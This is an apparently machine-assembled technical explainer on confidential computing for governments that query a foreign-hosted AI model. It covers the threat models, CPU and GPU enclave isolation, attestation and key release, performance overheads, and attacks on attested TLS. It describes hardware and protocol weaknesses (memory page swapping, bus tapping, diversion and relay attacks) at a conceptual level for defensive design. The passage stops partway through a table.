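# Confidential computing between states that share a hosted AI model

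## The parties, what each wants hidden, and from whom

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on somebody else's machine while keeping the machine's owner out of the program's memory. Its usual customers rent cloud servers and want to hide their data from the provider. Governments now have a similar problem. A government may want to use a powerful AI model that it does not own, on machines that another state, a company or a consortium controls, without showing anyone there what it asks. The model's owner may be willing to sell answers but not to let anyone copy the model. Whether the hardware can protect both the queries and the model depends first on who controls the machines.

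The user state, U, is the government that sends questions to the model. The host, H, owns or operates the machines on which the model runs. The developer, D, owns the model. For example, U's trade ministry might want to try out a negotiating position on the model a week before talks with H's government, without H reading the draft.

### Two secrets that meet in one calculation

D wants to hide the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without D. U wants to hide its query data: everything it sends to the model, including attached documents, everything it gets back, and the intermediate numbers the machine computes along the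 way.

Both secrets have to be in the clear at the moment of computation, and the arithmetic shows why. The model cuts a question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, take apart step by step, each list has 3,072 entries. The processor then multiplies these lists by tables of weights, layer after layer. If one row of such a table holds the weights 2 and −1, and the list for a token holds 3 and 5, the result is 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. Each product takes one number from D's secret and one from U's. Ordinary encryption scrambles numbers so thoroughly that multiplying the scrambled versions gives nothing useful, so the machine has to decrypt first. (Homomorphic encryption allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic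 judged it too immature for models of this size.)

The intermediate values a model computes from U's question need as much protection as the question itself, because a host that never saw the text could still reconstruct most of it from them. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to rebuild prompts from the intermediate values that an unprotected graphics processor would handle, and it recovered the prompts with almost 80% accuracy.

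The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, distinguishes data in transit across a network, data at rest in storage and data in use (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Encryption already covers the first two. U can encrypt its question on the way to the data centre, and D can encrypt the weights on the disk, but both protections end when the machine loads the data into memory to work on it. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the operator of an ordinary cloud can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction.

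### What a government's questions give away

OpenAI's public reports on accounts it has banned give some evidence of what a host can learn. In February 2026 it described an account that it tied to Chinese law enforcement. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". The same user asked for help planning a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but weeks later, according to CyberScoop, new prompts from the account indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. Lyngaas' *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* reports that the official treated the chatbot "like a diary", with entries on operators who allegedly posed as US immigration officials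 to frighten a dissident.

Questions to the model can also point to sources and contacts. An earlier covert operation used ChatGPT to translate messages from Chinese and to write apparent marketing material, which claimed that the operation used social engineering to try to recruit intelligence sources. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) adds that the operation used the model to work on correspondence to a US senator about a nomination, though OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent it.

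States also want to hide gaps in their officials' knowledge, which questions to a model can reveal. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Britain's technology secretary under freedom of information law, and that they included requests to define "quantum" and "digital inclusion". Those gaps are harmless, but a series of elementary questions about a neighbour's air defences or the legal basis for a sanctions package would reveal more harmful ones.

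The Chinese cases rest on OpenAI's own attribution, and they involve people breaking the rules of a consumer product, which is very different from a ministry using a model under contract. They do show that a developer that runs its own machines can and does read what users type. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, reports the language in which one network of accounts wrote its prompts.

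### Three arrangements

Writers on commercial AI describe a conflict between three parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, each of whom treats the other two as possible thieves. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) note in *ASCEND-CC* that the older cloud setting had one customer who distrusted one operator and owned all the secrets in the enclave. Now a single enclave has to hold secrets from two owners who do not trust each other. H also has to worry that software it agrees to run but cannot inspect might be malicious, a risk that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes.

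Between states the three roles can fall in different places.

| Arrangement | Who physically has the machines | Who has only network access | Secret that needs an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and D are the same party | H/D | U | U's query data, against H/D |
| H is a neutral or joint host, separate from D | H | U and D | U's query data and D's weights, both against H |
| The machines stand on U's territory | U, or an operator within U's reach | D | D's weights, against U |

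The first row describes how most people use a commercial model today, except that the user is a government. Dhar and colleagues mention this case, in which the cloud provider also offers the model. U deals with one party that has the machines, owns the weights and probably wrote the software.

A neutral or joint host separates these powers. A third country or a consortium runs the data centre, and D sends its encrypted weights there. This arrangement demands the most from the hardware, which must hide both D's weights and U's questions from H. U must also make sure the software inside the enclave does not secretly pass U's questions to D.

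In the third row, U's questions stay on its own territory. Commercial vendors already sell something similar. NVIDIA describes customers who run proprietary models on infrastructure they operate themselves, while the model's owner demands guarantees that these customers cannot extract the model. U needs an enclave to hide its questions from the people running the machines only if they work for a foreign company rather than for U.

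A remote user never holds the weights. U sends and receives text, and the weights stay in a building that U cannot enter, so D needs no enclave to hide them from U. (U could still train another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation, but an enclave would not stop that either.) D may still want an enclave to protect the weights from burglars or its own staff, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models with dangerous capabilities even the owner might give up direct access to the weights. U's privacy does not depend on that precaution. But U must send its questions to the machines, and whoever runs the machines can read them unless the hardware prevents it. Moving the machines to U's territory reverses the problem, because D then has to send the weights into somebody else's building.

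### Enclave, attestation, root of trust

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine that chip makers design so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside it. The consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change the data, or change the running code. The last two protections matter to U as well, since a host that could tamper with the calculation could give U's ministry bad advice. The possible outsiders the consortium lists include other programs on the machine, the infrastructure's owner, and anyone else with physical access. Most enclaves in today's data centres hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and are called confidential virtual machines.

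Attestation lets a distant party check what is running in the enclave. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded there, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It puts this hash, called the measurement, into a report with details such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key that the hardware protects. U compares the measurement with the value it expects before it sends anything, and D can withhold the key to its encrypted weights until the report has passed the same check. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested" environment. Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) excludes a server that has its enclave features switched on if nobody checks the reports.

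Every later check depends on the root of trust, which is the hardware secret and its vendor certificate. U has never seen the chip in H's data centre. It believes the signature on the report because a company such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has certified the signing key, and because it assumes that nobody has extracted the secret. The consortium argues that hardware removes the need for users to trust the operating system's vendor, the service provider and its administrators. Users must still trust the chip maker. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft framework for cloud attestation, acknowledges that a verifier cannot detect forged measurements if somebody compromises the root.

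Even with all three in place, the consortium says it aims only to cut the operator's access far enough that breaking in is no longer "economically or logically viable" while the program runs. It disclaims absolute security and admits that it is assuming a certain kind of attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

### When the host is a state

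That admission matters a great deal for U. MITRE's draft shows that designers of commercial systems mainly want to guard against a malicious insider at the cloud provider, or an intruder with the same privileges, who controls the host's software, network and disks. MITRE does not assume that this person can open up the processor, and it leaves the provider's own security staff to prevent probing and other physical attacks. This is reasonable for a commercial cloud, because the company wants to keep its customers and so uses its guards and cameras to stop rogue employees. Batan Arachchige and colleagues similarly treat the provider as "honest-but-curious" (it runs the computation correctly but looks at whatever it can see), reasoning that providers care about their reputation.

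If H is a state that wants U's negotiating draft, the guards at the data centre work for the attacker, and an employee who takes a server to a laboratory is following orders. H also has years to try and can practise on identical servers. A thief inside a cloud company has to weigh the resale value of a customer's data against the risk of prison, whereas an intelligence service might gladly pay for a laboratory to read one foreign ministry's traffic.

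The consortium's 2022 analysis excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope, which are the attacks a state is best equipped to carry out. The documents differ somewhat on cruder physical attacks. The consortium counted monitoring the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, as within its scope, but ANSSI reported three years later that hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets. In the consortium's own 2026 text, part of the protection depends on the data centre's physical security, which U cannot rely on because H provides it.

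A state can also compel others to help it. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that governments can request data from providers in their jurisdiction even when the data is stored overseas, so choosing a private company as H does not rule out access by H's government. MITRE's list of adversaries includes an attestation service coerced into issuing valid-looking approvals for the wrong machine. ANSSI notes that the threat model of confidential computing excludes attacks by the manufacturer, or by anyone with enough power over suppliers to obtain the keys in the hardware. Enclaves also cannot stop H from switching the machines off.

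ANSSI and the RAND research institute give different advice on confidential computing, partly because they consider different threats. A RAND report, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, strongly recommends the technology to owners guarding their own weights against theft by the most capable states, provided that the enclave includes protection against physical attack. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, which is the threat U faces whenever H turns hostile. It still recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence.

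ANSSI advises anyone in that position to move to a provider they trust or to dedicated hardware in a building they control. For U, the second option means the third arrangement, with the machines in its own territory. D would then have to hide its weights from a state that has the machines and the time and laboratories to attack them.

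## How processors isolate a running model from the host

Suppose U's trade ministry sends its draft negotiating position to a model on a server in H's building. The server has an Intel or AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, the graphics processors that do nearly all of a large model's arithmetic. H also runs the hypervisor, the software that starts virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The model's serving software runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The draft must travel from the network card into that virtual machine, then to the GPUs and back. H owns all the hardware along this route.

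### From the network card into memory

The draft arrives encrypted under TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web pages. U's computer shares the session key with whichever program answers it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe services where the provider's front end decrypts the question and forwards it to the enclave. In such a service, H would have the draft before the hardware protection begins. U needs the TLS session to end inside the confidential virtual machine, so that none of H's programs ever holds the key.

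The network card cannot write into the virtual machine's private memory, so it puts the encrypted packets in a shared area that H can also read. The virtual machine copies them into private memory and decrypts them there. The hypervisor can observe the encrypted packets and when they arrive, and it can delay or drop them.

Once the draft is in private memory, the processor has to keep the hypervisor from reading it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD does this. A small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that all data passes through on its way to the memory chips. The hypervisor cannot read the key. Data stays unencrypted inside the processor, and the controller encrypts it before sending it to memory. When the virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes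 over, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the registers, the processor's innermost working storage.

Intel's equivalent, TDX, also gives each virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts data in the memory controller. On servers with two Intel processors, a dedicated circuit also encrypts the traffic between them, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

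### Who owns which page

Encryption alone does not stop H from tampering with the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor decides which piece of physical memory each of the virtual machine's addresses refers to, so it could swap one piece for another without decrypting either. Researchers carried out such attacks on earlier versions of AMD's memory encryption, which did not check where the encrypted memory was.

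SEV-SNP, the current version, adds a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page belongs in that machine's memory, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine reads or writes private memory.

Say the draft is at the virtual machine's address 7, which physical page 100 backs, and H wants the model to read a doctored draft instead:

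1. H assigns physical page 200 to the virtual machine at address 7. The hardware automatically marks the new entry "not accepted", and only the virtual machine can change that.
2. H redirects address 7 from page 100 to page 200.
3. The virtual machine reads address 7. The processor finds an unaccepted page and raises an error.
4. The virtual machine accepted address 7 long ago, so the error can only mean that somebody has swapped the page. It should shut down.

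The hardware detects the swap, but the last step, responding to it, depends on the software inside the enclave. If the operating system there simply accepted the page again, H could switch between the two pages at any time.

Intel instead uses a program it has signed, called the TDX module, to maintain the address tables for private memory. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor must use the module to add or remove a page, and the virtual machine must accept a new page before using it. U therefore relies on this software as well as on Intel's circuits.

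H keeps a good deal of control under either system. The hypervisor schedules the virtual machine and can pause or kill it. It can also monitor which pages the virtual machine accesses and how long operations take, and read anything in the shared pages. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design still relies on H, which keeps the building, not to physically attack the chip.

### Crossing to the GPU

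The processor cannot run a large model at a useful speed by itself, so the virtual machine has to send the draft to a GPU. The draft travels over PCIe, a standard connection that engineers routinely tap with off-the-shelf analysers when they debug new chips. NVIDIA introduced protection for data on this connection in its Hopper generation (the H100) and kept it in the next one, Blackwell.

When the server starts, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a secret master key, and the driver checks a signed report from the GPU. Both sides then derive separate keys from the master key for each kind of traffic and each direction, and the host holds none of them. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) count 44 of these keys on the H100: six for the controller, six for a second security engine, and 32 for the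 eight engines that copy data.

To send the draft to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a "bounce buffer", a shared area of memory that H can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. Both ends also keep a running count that they use in the encryption, so H cannot record a valid message and resend it later.

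Gu and colleagues tested how much the host can still learn. They dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor's side and found that the commands were encrypted but their headers were not. One header field, which gives the number of parts in a message, can reveal the type of command "with high accuracy" when that number is above one. They also timed 4,394 transfers and found that the largest, at 4,096 bytes, took noticeably longer than the small ones. These leaks let H follow some of what the GPU is doing, but they don't expose the text of the draft.

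H might also try the GPU's control registers, which let an administrator inspect and configure the card. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all of the roughly four million register positions on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. The card in confidential mode returned zero for 99.78% of the reads and a real value for only 1,042 positions. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those positions do, and they have called on the company to explain them. They could study the driver because part of its source is public, but much of what they write about the GPU's internal firmware is informed guesswork.

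According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), confidential mode also restricts other ways into the card. It disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic information about the card's health.

NVIDIA's scheme needs two enclaves because the virtual machine handles the draft unencrypted before re-encrypting it for the GPU. U and D therefore depend on both NVIDIA and the processor maker (Intel or AMD), and a serious flaw in either company's product exposes the draft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that would avoid this, in which only the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) can decrypt the data, and the processor passes it along encrypted.

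An accelerator with no protection of its own can also work with an enclave, through what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging. Either the hardware lets only the enclave's processor cores talk to the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Both versions block other software on the server from reaching the accelerator. But the data crosses the PCIe connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight". According to Gu and colleagues, HIX, an academic design that changed the interconnect to restrict access to the GPU, also had no defence against hardware attacks on the PCIe link or on GPU memory. Bridging may be enough against a dishonest administrator with a password, but it would be a poor choice against a state that can attach a recorder to the connector and collect the draft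 along with D's weights as they load.

### Inside the GPU's memory

A Hopper GPU stores the draft and the weights unencrypted in its memory. The memory chips are in the same sealed package as the processor, and Hopper protects them only with access control. It can reserve a large share of the memory, for example 90%, as a protected region and block direct reads and writes from outside. Before the GPU can be reassigned to another virtual machine, its security engine deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

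Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA left this memory unencrypted because an attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring inside to read it, which the designers considered highly impractical. U and D cannot assume the attack is impractical for H if H is a state with a chip laboratory, especially as the weights stay unencrypted for as long as the model is loaded.

Blackwell is harder to describe because the name covers products with different memory designs. The RTX PRO 6000 keeps its memory chips outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's release notes say the card encrypts the traffic between the two. The B200 and B300, which data centres use for the largest models, have their memory inside the package, as Hopper does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data stays encrypted "in GPU memory" on the B200,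 but the paper measures speed and assumes the security works. NVIDIA's white paper, however, describes the GPU decrypting data on its way into protected memory. Until NVIDIA says plainly that the B200 encrypts its own memory, U and D should plan as though it does not.

### When one GPU is too small

Large models do not fit on one GPU. Engineers often store each weight in one byte, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone need six GPUs. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results at every layer over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The SpliTEE experiments showed that someone who captures intermediate values can rebuild much of the question.

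Hopper does not encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA offers a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts the data between processor and GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the NVLink traffic "remains unencrypted". A software attacker still has to get past the firewall on each GPU, but a physical attacker can avoid the firewalls by tapping NVLink. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, so U has good reason to insist on Blackwell or later if the model needs more than one GPU.

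A model with two trillion one-byte weights doesn't fit in the roughly 1,460 gigabytes of memory on eight B200s, so it has to span two servers or use a more compressed format. A network card can normally copy data directly from one GPU's memory to another's, but according to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode currently blocks this. The data has to go from the first GPU through a bounce buffer to that GPU's virtual machine, over the network to the second virtual machine, and through another bounce buffer to the second GPU. NVIDIA's keys protect the data only between each virtual machine and its GPU, so the two virtual machines have to encrypt the network traffic in software with their own key to prevent H from reading it.

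Nobody has yet published a good measurement of this detour's overhead, and Asad and Grunseid omitted it. They expect a newer standard called TDISP to help, because it would let a GPU or network card join the enclave and exchange data directly with its private memory. TDISP needs support in both the processor and the device, and it was not yet available on the system they tested.

NVIDIA's other approach is to make the protected unit bigger. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises Vera Rubin NVL72, the generation after Blackwell, as a single security domain covering a full rack of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. That domain would hold any model of the sizes mentioned so far. But this is a claim from a sales page, and it needs the kind of outside examination that Gu and colleagues gave a single H100.

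The answer returns by the same route. The GPU encrypts each new token with the key for outgoing data and puts it in the bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it, re-encrypts it under U's TLS session and sends it to the network card, so H sees encrypted packets leave the building.

### What the protection costs in speed

Few hosts would offer confidential mode if it halved a model's speed. (Homomorphic encryption can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to Chrapek and colleagues.) The most detailed recent figures on the slowdown come from Asad and Grunseid of the firm Confidential.ai. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, once with the confidential features on and once with them off, keeping the disks, GPUs and model files the same. The language models they tested ranged from under one billion to 397 billion weights.

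The GPU's arithmetic hardly slowed down at all. The time went on communication, and first of all on commands. The processor has to tell the GPU to start each small piece of work, and sending that command over the encrypted channel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The difference of 12 microseconds sounds harmless, but a model produces its answer one token at a time and each token needs many commands. With a nine-billion-weight model serving eight requests at once, Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to about 185 commands per step:

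185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179, which almost exactly matches the increase in step time. Larger batches lose a smaller share of throughput because more requests share the same fixed delay.

Serving software also tends to copy each finished token back to the processor while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy. On an eight-billion-weight model with 64 simultaneous requests, the wait cut throughput by 39%.

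Better software removes most of both losses. Engineers can record a sequence of commands and submit it as one (NVIDIA calls the recording a CUDA graph), and they can move the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU keeps computing. In a synthetic test, recording the commands reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. With these changes, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU ran within 1% of its normal speed at every load tested from one to 32 requests, though one combination of long questions and long answers still lost 6.5%. The standard serving programs did not yet include these changes, so a host that installs one unmodified may well see the 30 to 40% losses.

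Encrypting NVLink took 11 to 18% of the raw bandwidth between GPUs and made small transfers about four times slower, an overhead that software cannot remove. (Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10% for the operation that sums results across GPUs, but their own readings, 185 gigabytes per second falling to 156, give 16%.) The GPUs exchange most data while the model reads the question, so the overall slowdown is smaller when the answer is long. On MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, encryption reduced throughput for a question of about 1,000 tokens by 14.4% when the answer ran to 256 tokens and by about 3% when it ran to 2,048. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved that 3% loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

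NVIDIA claims that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance. The company tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server with Intel TDX and patched software, at batch sizes from 4 to 256. Its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so the 98% figure describes the better results. NVIDIA's range is still reasonably consistent with the independent one.

Chrapek and colleagues asked whether a government or a hospital could run the model on the processor alone, without a GPU. They ran the Llama 2 models, which have 7 billion to 70 billion weights, in TDX and in SGX, an older Intel enclave that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. Using only the processor avoids Hopper's unencrypted memory and the transfer of data to the GPU, and they found that it can be cheaper than a confidential H100 for some work. But the 70-billion-weight model did not fit in the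 memory attached to one processor, and on two processors it was slower than one word every 200 milliseconds, which is roughly human reading speed. GPUs are the only realistic choice for the trillion-weight models that U is likely to want.

| Measured by | Hardware and work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software, 1 to 32 requests | under 1% |
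| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 32 requests, long answers | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 32 requests, short answers | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched software, batches of 4 to 256 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPUs | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors with TDX, no GPU | 12–24% |

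For example, suppose that U's civil service needs 600,000 tokens per second at its busiest hour. Asad and Grunseid measured 6,042 tokens per second without protection and 5,717 with it, a loss of 5.4%, on each eight-GPU server handling 128 requests at a time.

Without protection: 600,000 ÷ 6,042 = 99.3, so 100 servers, or 800 GPUs.

With protection: 600,000 ÷ 5,717 = 104.9, so 105 servers, or 840 GPUs.

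U would pay for 40 extra GPUs. The bill rises faster than the percentage loss, because a workload that fills N servers needs N ÷ (1 − loss) of them in confidential mode. If the ministries mostly wanted short answers and the loss were 14.4%, work that fills 100 ordinary servers would need 117, which means 136 extra GPUs. If H ran unpatched software and the 39% loss from the single-GPU test held across the fleet, U would need 164 servers, which means 512 extra GPUs. The contract should therefore specify the serving software as well as the chips.

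## How attestation works and who gets the decryption keys

The isolation described so far protects U's draft only if the server in H's building uses it. H could start an ordinary virtual machine instead, or a confidential one with an extra program that copies every question, and U would receive the same answers. D has a similar worry about its weights, so both U and D rely on attestation to rule this out.

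### The messages

D first encrypts the weights with a key, K, and sends the encrypted file to H. H can copy the file, but nobody can use it without K. D keeps K in a key service, a program that releases keys only when set conditions are met. In this example, it runs on D's machines. D and U have each decided which software, chips and firmware to accept.

1. H to the enclave: H starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads, which produces the measurement.
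2. Enclave to D: the enclave asks for K.
3. D to the enclave: the key service sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
4. Enclave to its own chips: the enclave makes a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and hashes the public key together with the challenge. The processor puts this hash in a free field of its report, adds the measurement, the chip's identity and the firmware versions, and signs the whole. The GPU signs a report of its own.
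5. Enclave to D: the enclave sends both reports, its public key and the vendors' certificates. They travel over H's network.
6. D to the enclave: if everything checks out, the key service encrypts K with the enclave's public key and sends it. H can see this message go by but lacks the private key. The enclave recovers K and decrypts the weights.
7. U to the enclave: U opens an encrypted connection and sends a challenge of its own.
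8. Enclave to U: the enclave returns new reports that contain U's challenge and a value meant to tie them to this connection.
9. U to the enclave: U checks the reports and only then sends the draft.

The enclave here builds its report in the same way as Cocos AI, a platform on which several organisations can compute on private data together. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI engineers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the design step by step. U repeats D's checks because D might have approved software that sends U's questions to D.

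To check a signature, D and U follow a chain of certificates. On an AMD server, a key specific to the chip signs the report. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate for the chip's key, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. U only needs an authentic copy of the root public key beforehand. Intel's reports lead to an Intel root key in the same way, and the GPU's report leads to an NVIDIA root key.

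They then compare the report with their reference values, the list of what they expect. Cocos AI keeps this list in a policy file that covers the measurement, the chip's identity, the minimum firmware versions and various settings.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains the challenge | The chip signed it after the challenge went out | Whether the party delivering the report is the enclave |
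| The certificates lead to the vendor's root | The vendor certified the signing key | Whether somebody has copied that key, and where the machine stands |
| The firmware meets the minimum version | The chip has the fixes known so far | Flaws nobody has published |
| The measurement matches | The enclave started with exactly the expected software | Whether that software is honest, and what happened to it later |
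| The GPU's report is valid | NVIDIA certified the GPU that signed it | Whether that GPU is the one attached to this enclave |
| The free field contains the right hash | The enclave's software supplied that value | Whether the enclave alone has the private key |

The measurement records the enclave's state at startup. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in cloud confidential virtual machines, describes attestation as a check on a workload's "initial state". If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the serving software, the measurement stays the same.

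H might try to pair a genuine enclave with a report from a GPU somewhere else. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine has to prevent this by sending data only to the GPU whose report it has checked. U can rely on the driver because it is part of the measured software.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware copies whatever the enclave supplies into the report's free field without interpreting it. A genuine report can therefore contain a public key whose private half somebody else has guessed. They mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some forms of an instruction for generating random numbers could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They don't claim that anyone has broken an attested connection this way.

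Keeping the reference values up to date also takes work. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that a single measurement register on an ordinary server can combine the firmware version, processor patches and start-up settings, and that any update changes its value completely. If H's servers have three firmware versions, four patch levels and two settings, that register has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 legitimate values. U could ask H for the list, but H could then add a value for a machine that has been tampered with. U would be safer insisting on a single approved build for every server its questions can reach.

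### Why old firmware must lose the key

Firmware is the built-in software that runs parts of the chip, including the part that signs reports. It sometimes has flaws that would let H into the enclave, and vendors release new versions to fix them. U and D need to know which version a server has, but a server with flawed firmware might report a false version.

AMD's answer is to make the signing key depend on the version. According to Sardar and colleagues, the firmware derives the key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of its security-critical components:

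signing key = f(chip secret, firmware version)

Suppose H's chip is running version 7. It signs with f(secret, 7), and AMD has a certificate for that key. After an update to version 8, the chip signs with f(secret, 8), a different key with its own certificate. If the derivation works as intended, a chip running version 7 cannot compute the key for version 8, so an old server cannot pass itself off as an updated one.

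But AMD's certificate for the version 7 key remains valid after somebody finds a flaw in version 7. H can leave a server on the old version, and the enclave there will still produce a genuine report. If D's key service still accepts version 7, it will send K to an enclave that H knows how to open. D must therefore raise its minimum to version 8 as soon as it learns of the flaw.

The model's owner must prevent even one leak of the decryption key, because the host already has the encrypted weights on disk. Once the host has the key, it has the model permanently, and no later patch will help. A user that accepts a flawed enclave also suffers a serious loss, since the questions it sent there are exposed, but it can stop sending more.

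Raising the minimum can also interrupt service. If D raises it on Monday and H needs until Friday to update its servers, any server that restarts before it is updated cannot load the model. Enclaves that were already running still have K in memory. D can write the serving software to delete K unless it passes a new check at regular intervals, but this only helps if H has not already broken in and copied K.

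### Who does the checking

U can verify reports on its own computers or ask a verification service to do it. Miladinovic and colleagues describe two standard arrangements. In the "background-check" model, the enclave sends its evidence to U, and U checks it or forwards it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the enclave first gets a signed approval from the verifier, then shows it to U.

Chip vendors run such services themselves. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS used Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service to test attestation on Google Cloud servers that combined Intel processors with H100 GPUs. The services save U from having to understand every vendor's report format, but U has to trust a one-line approval, and MITRE's draft warns that somebody could coerce the service into giving it.

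Cocos AI's client does the checking locally, which seems the better choice for a government. U would still need the vendors' root keys and would have to fetch certificates from them. It can store the certificates, but it needs fresh revocation lists, which name the keys the vendors have withdrawn. With last month's list, U might accept a key that AMD withdrew last week.

### How a connection can end at the wrong machine

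In 2026 a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, and showed that the step where U connects to the enclave was badly designed in several real systems.

On the ordinary web, a server shows a certificate with its name and proves that it has the matching private key. Some attested TLS designs, including Intel's RA-TLS, send the attestation evidence in place of that certificate, so U learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can redirect such a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in an enclave, which they call a diversion attack. According to slides from the developers' conference FOSDEM (2026), this is possible because no certificate establishes the server's identity and the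 measurement does not include its name.

For example, H could route the trade ministry's connection to an identical server in an intelligence laboratory, where technicians have already compromised the enclave. The server would still pass U's checks, because the chip is real, the measurement matches and the report contains U's challenge. Sardar and colleagues conclude that one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could endanger all attested TLS connections.

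*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation owns a machine. It argues that diverting traffic is dangerous only if the traffic reaches a machine that somebody can physically attack, and that proof of ownership rules this out. The proof would stop an outsider from diverting U's traffic away from H's data centre. It would not stop H from diverting the traffic to the machine in the laboratory, because H owns that machine too.

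U could instead accept only chips whose identities its inspectors recorded in the data centre. But participants in the standards work have asked how a client would get a list of legitimate chip identities, and H could still take a listed chip to the laboratory.

### Borrowed reports

In a relay attack, the attacker answers U's connection himself and presents a report obtained from the real enclave. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that analyses formal descriptions of security protocols, to test seven ways of binding a report to a connection. The seven differ in what the enclave puts in the free field, and all of them allowed relay attacks.

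| Contents of the free field | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| 1. The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's AI system, as listed in July 2026 |
| 2. A separate random number sent for attestation | – |
| 3. The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | – |
| 4. The server's public key | – |
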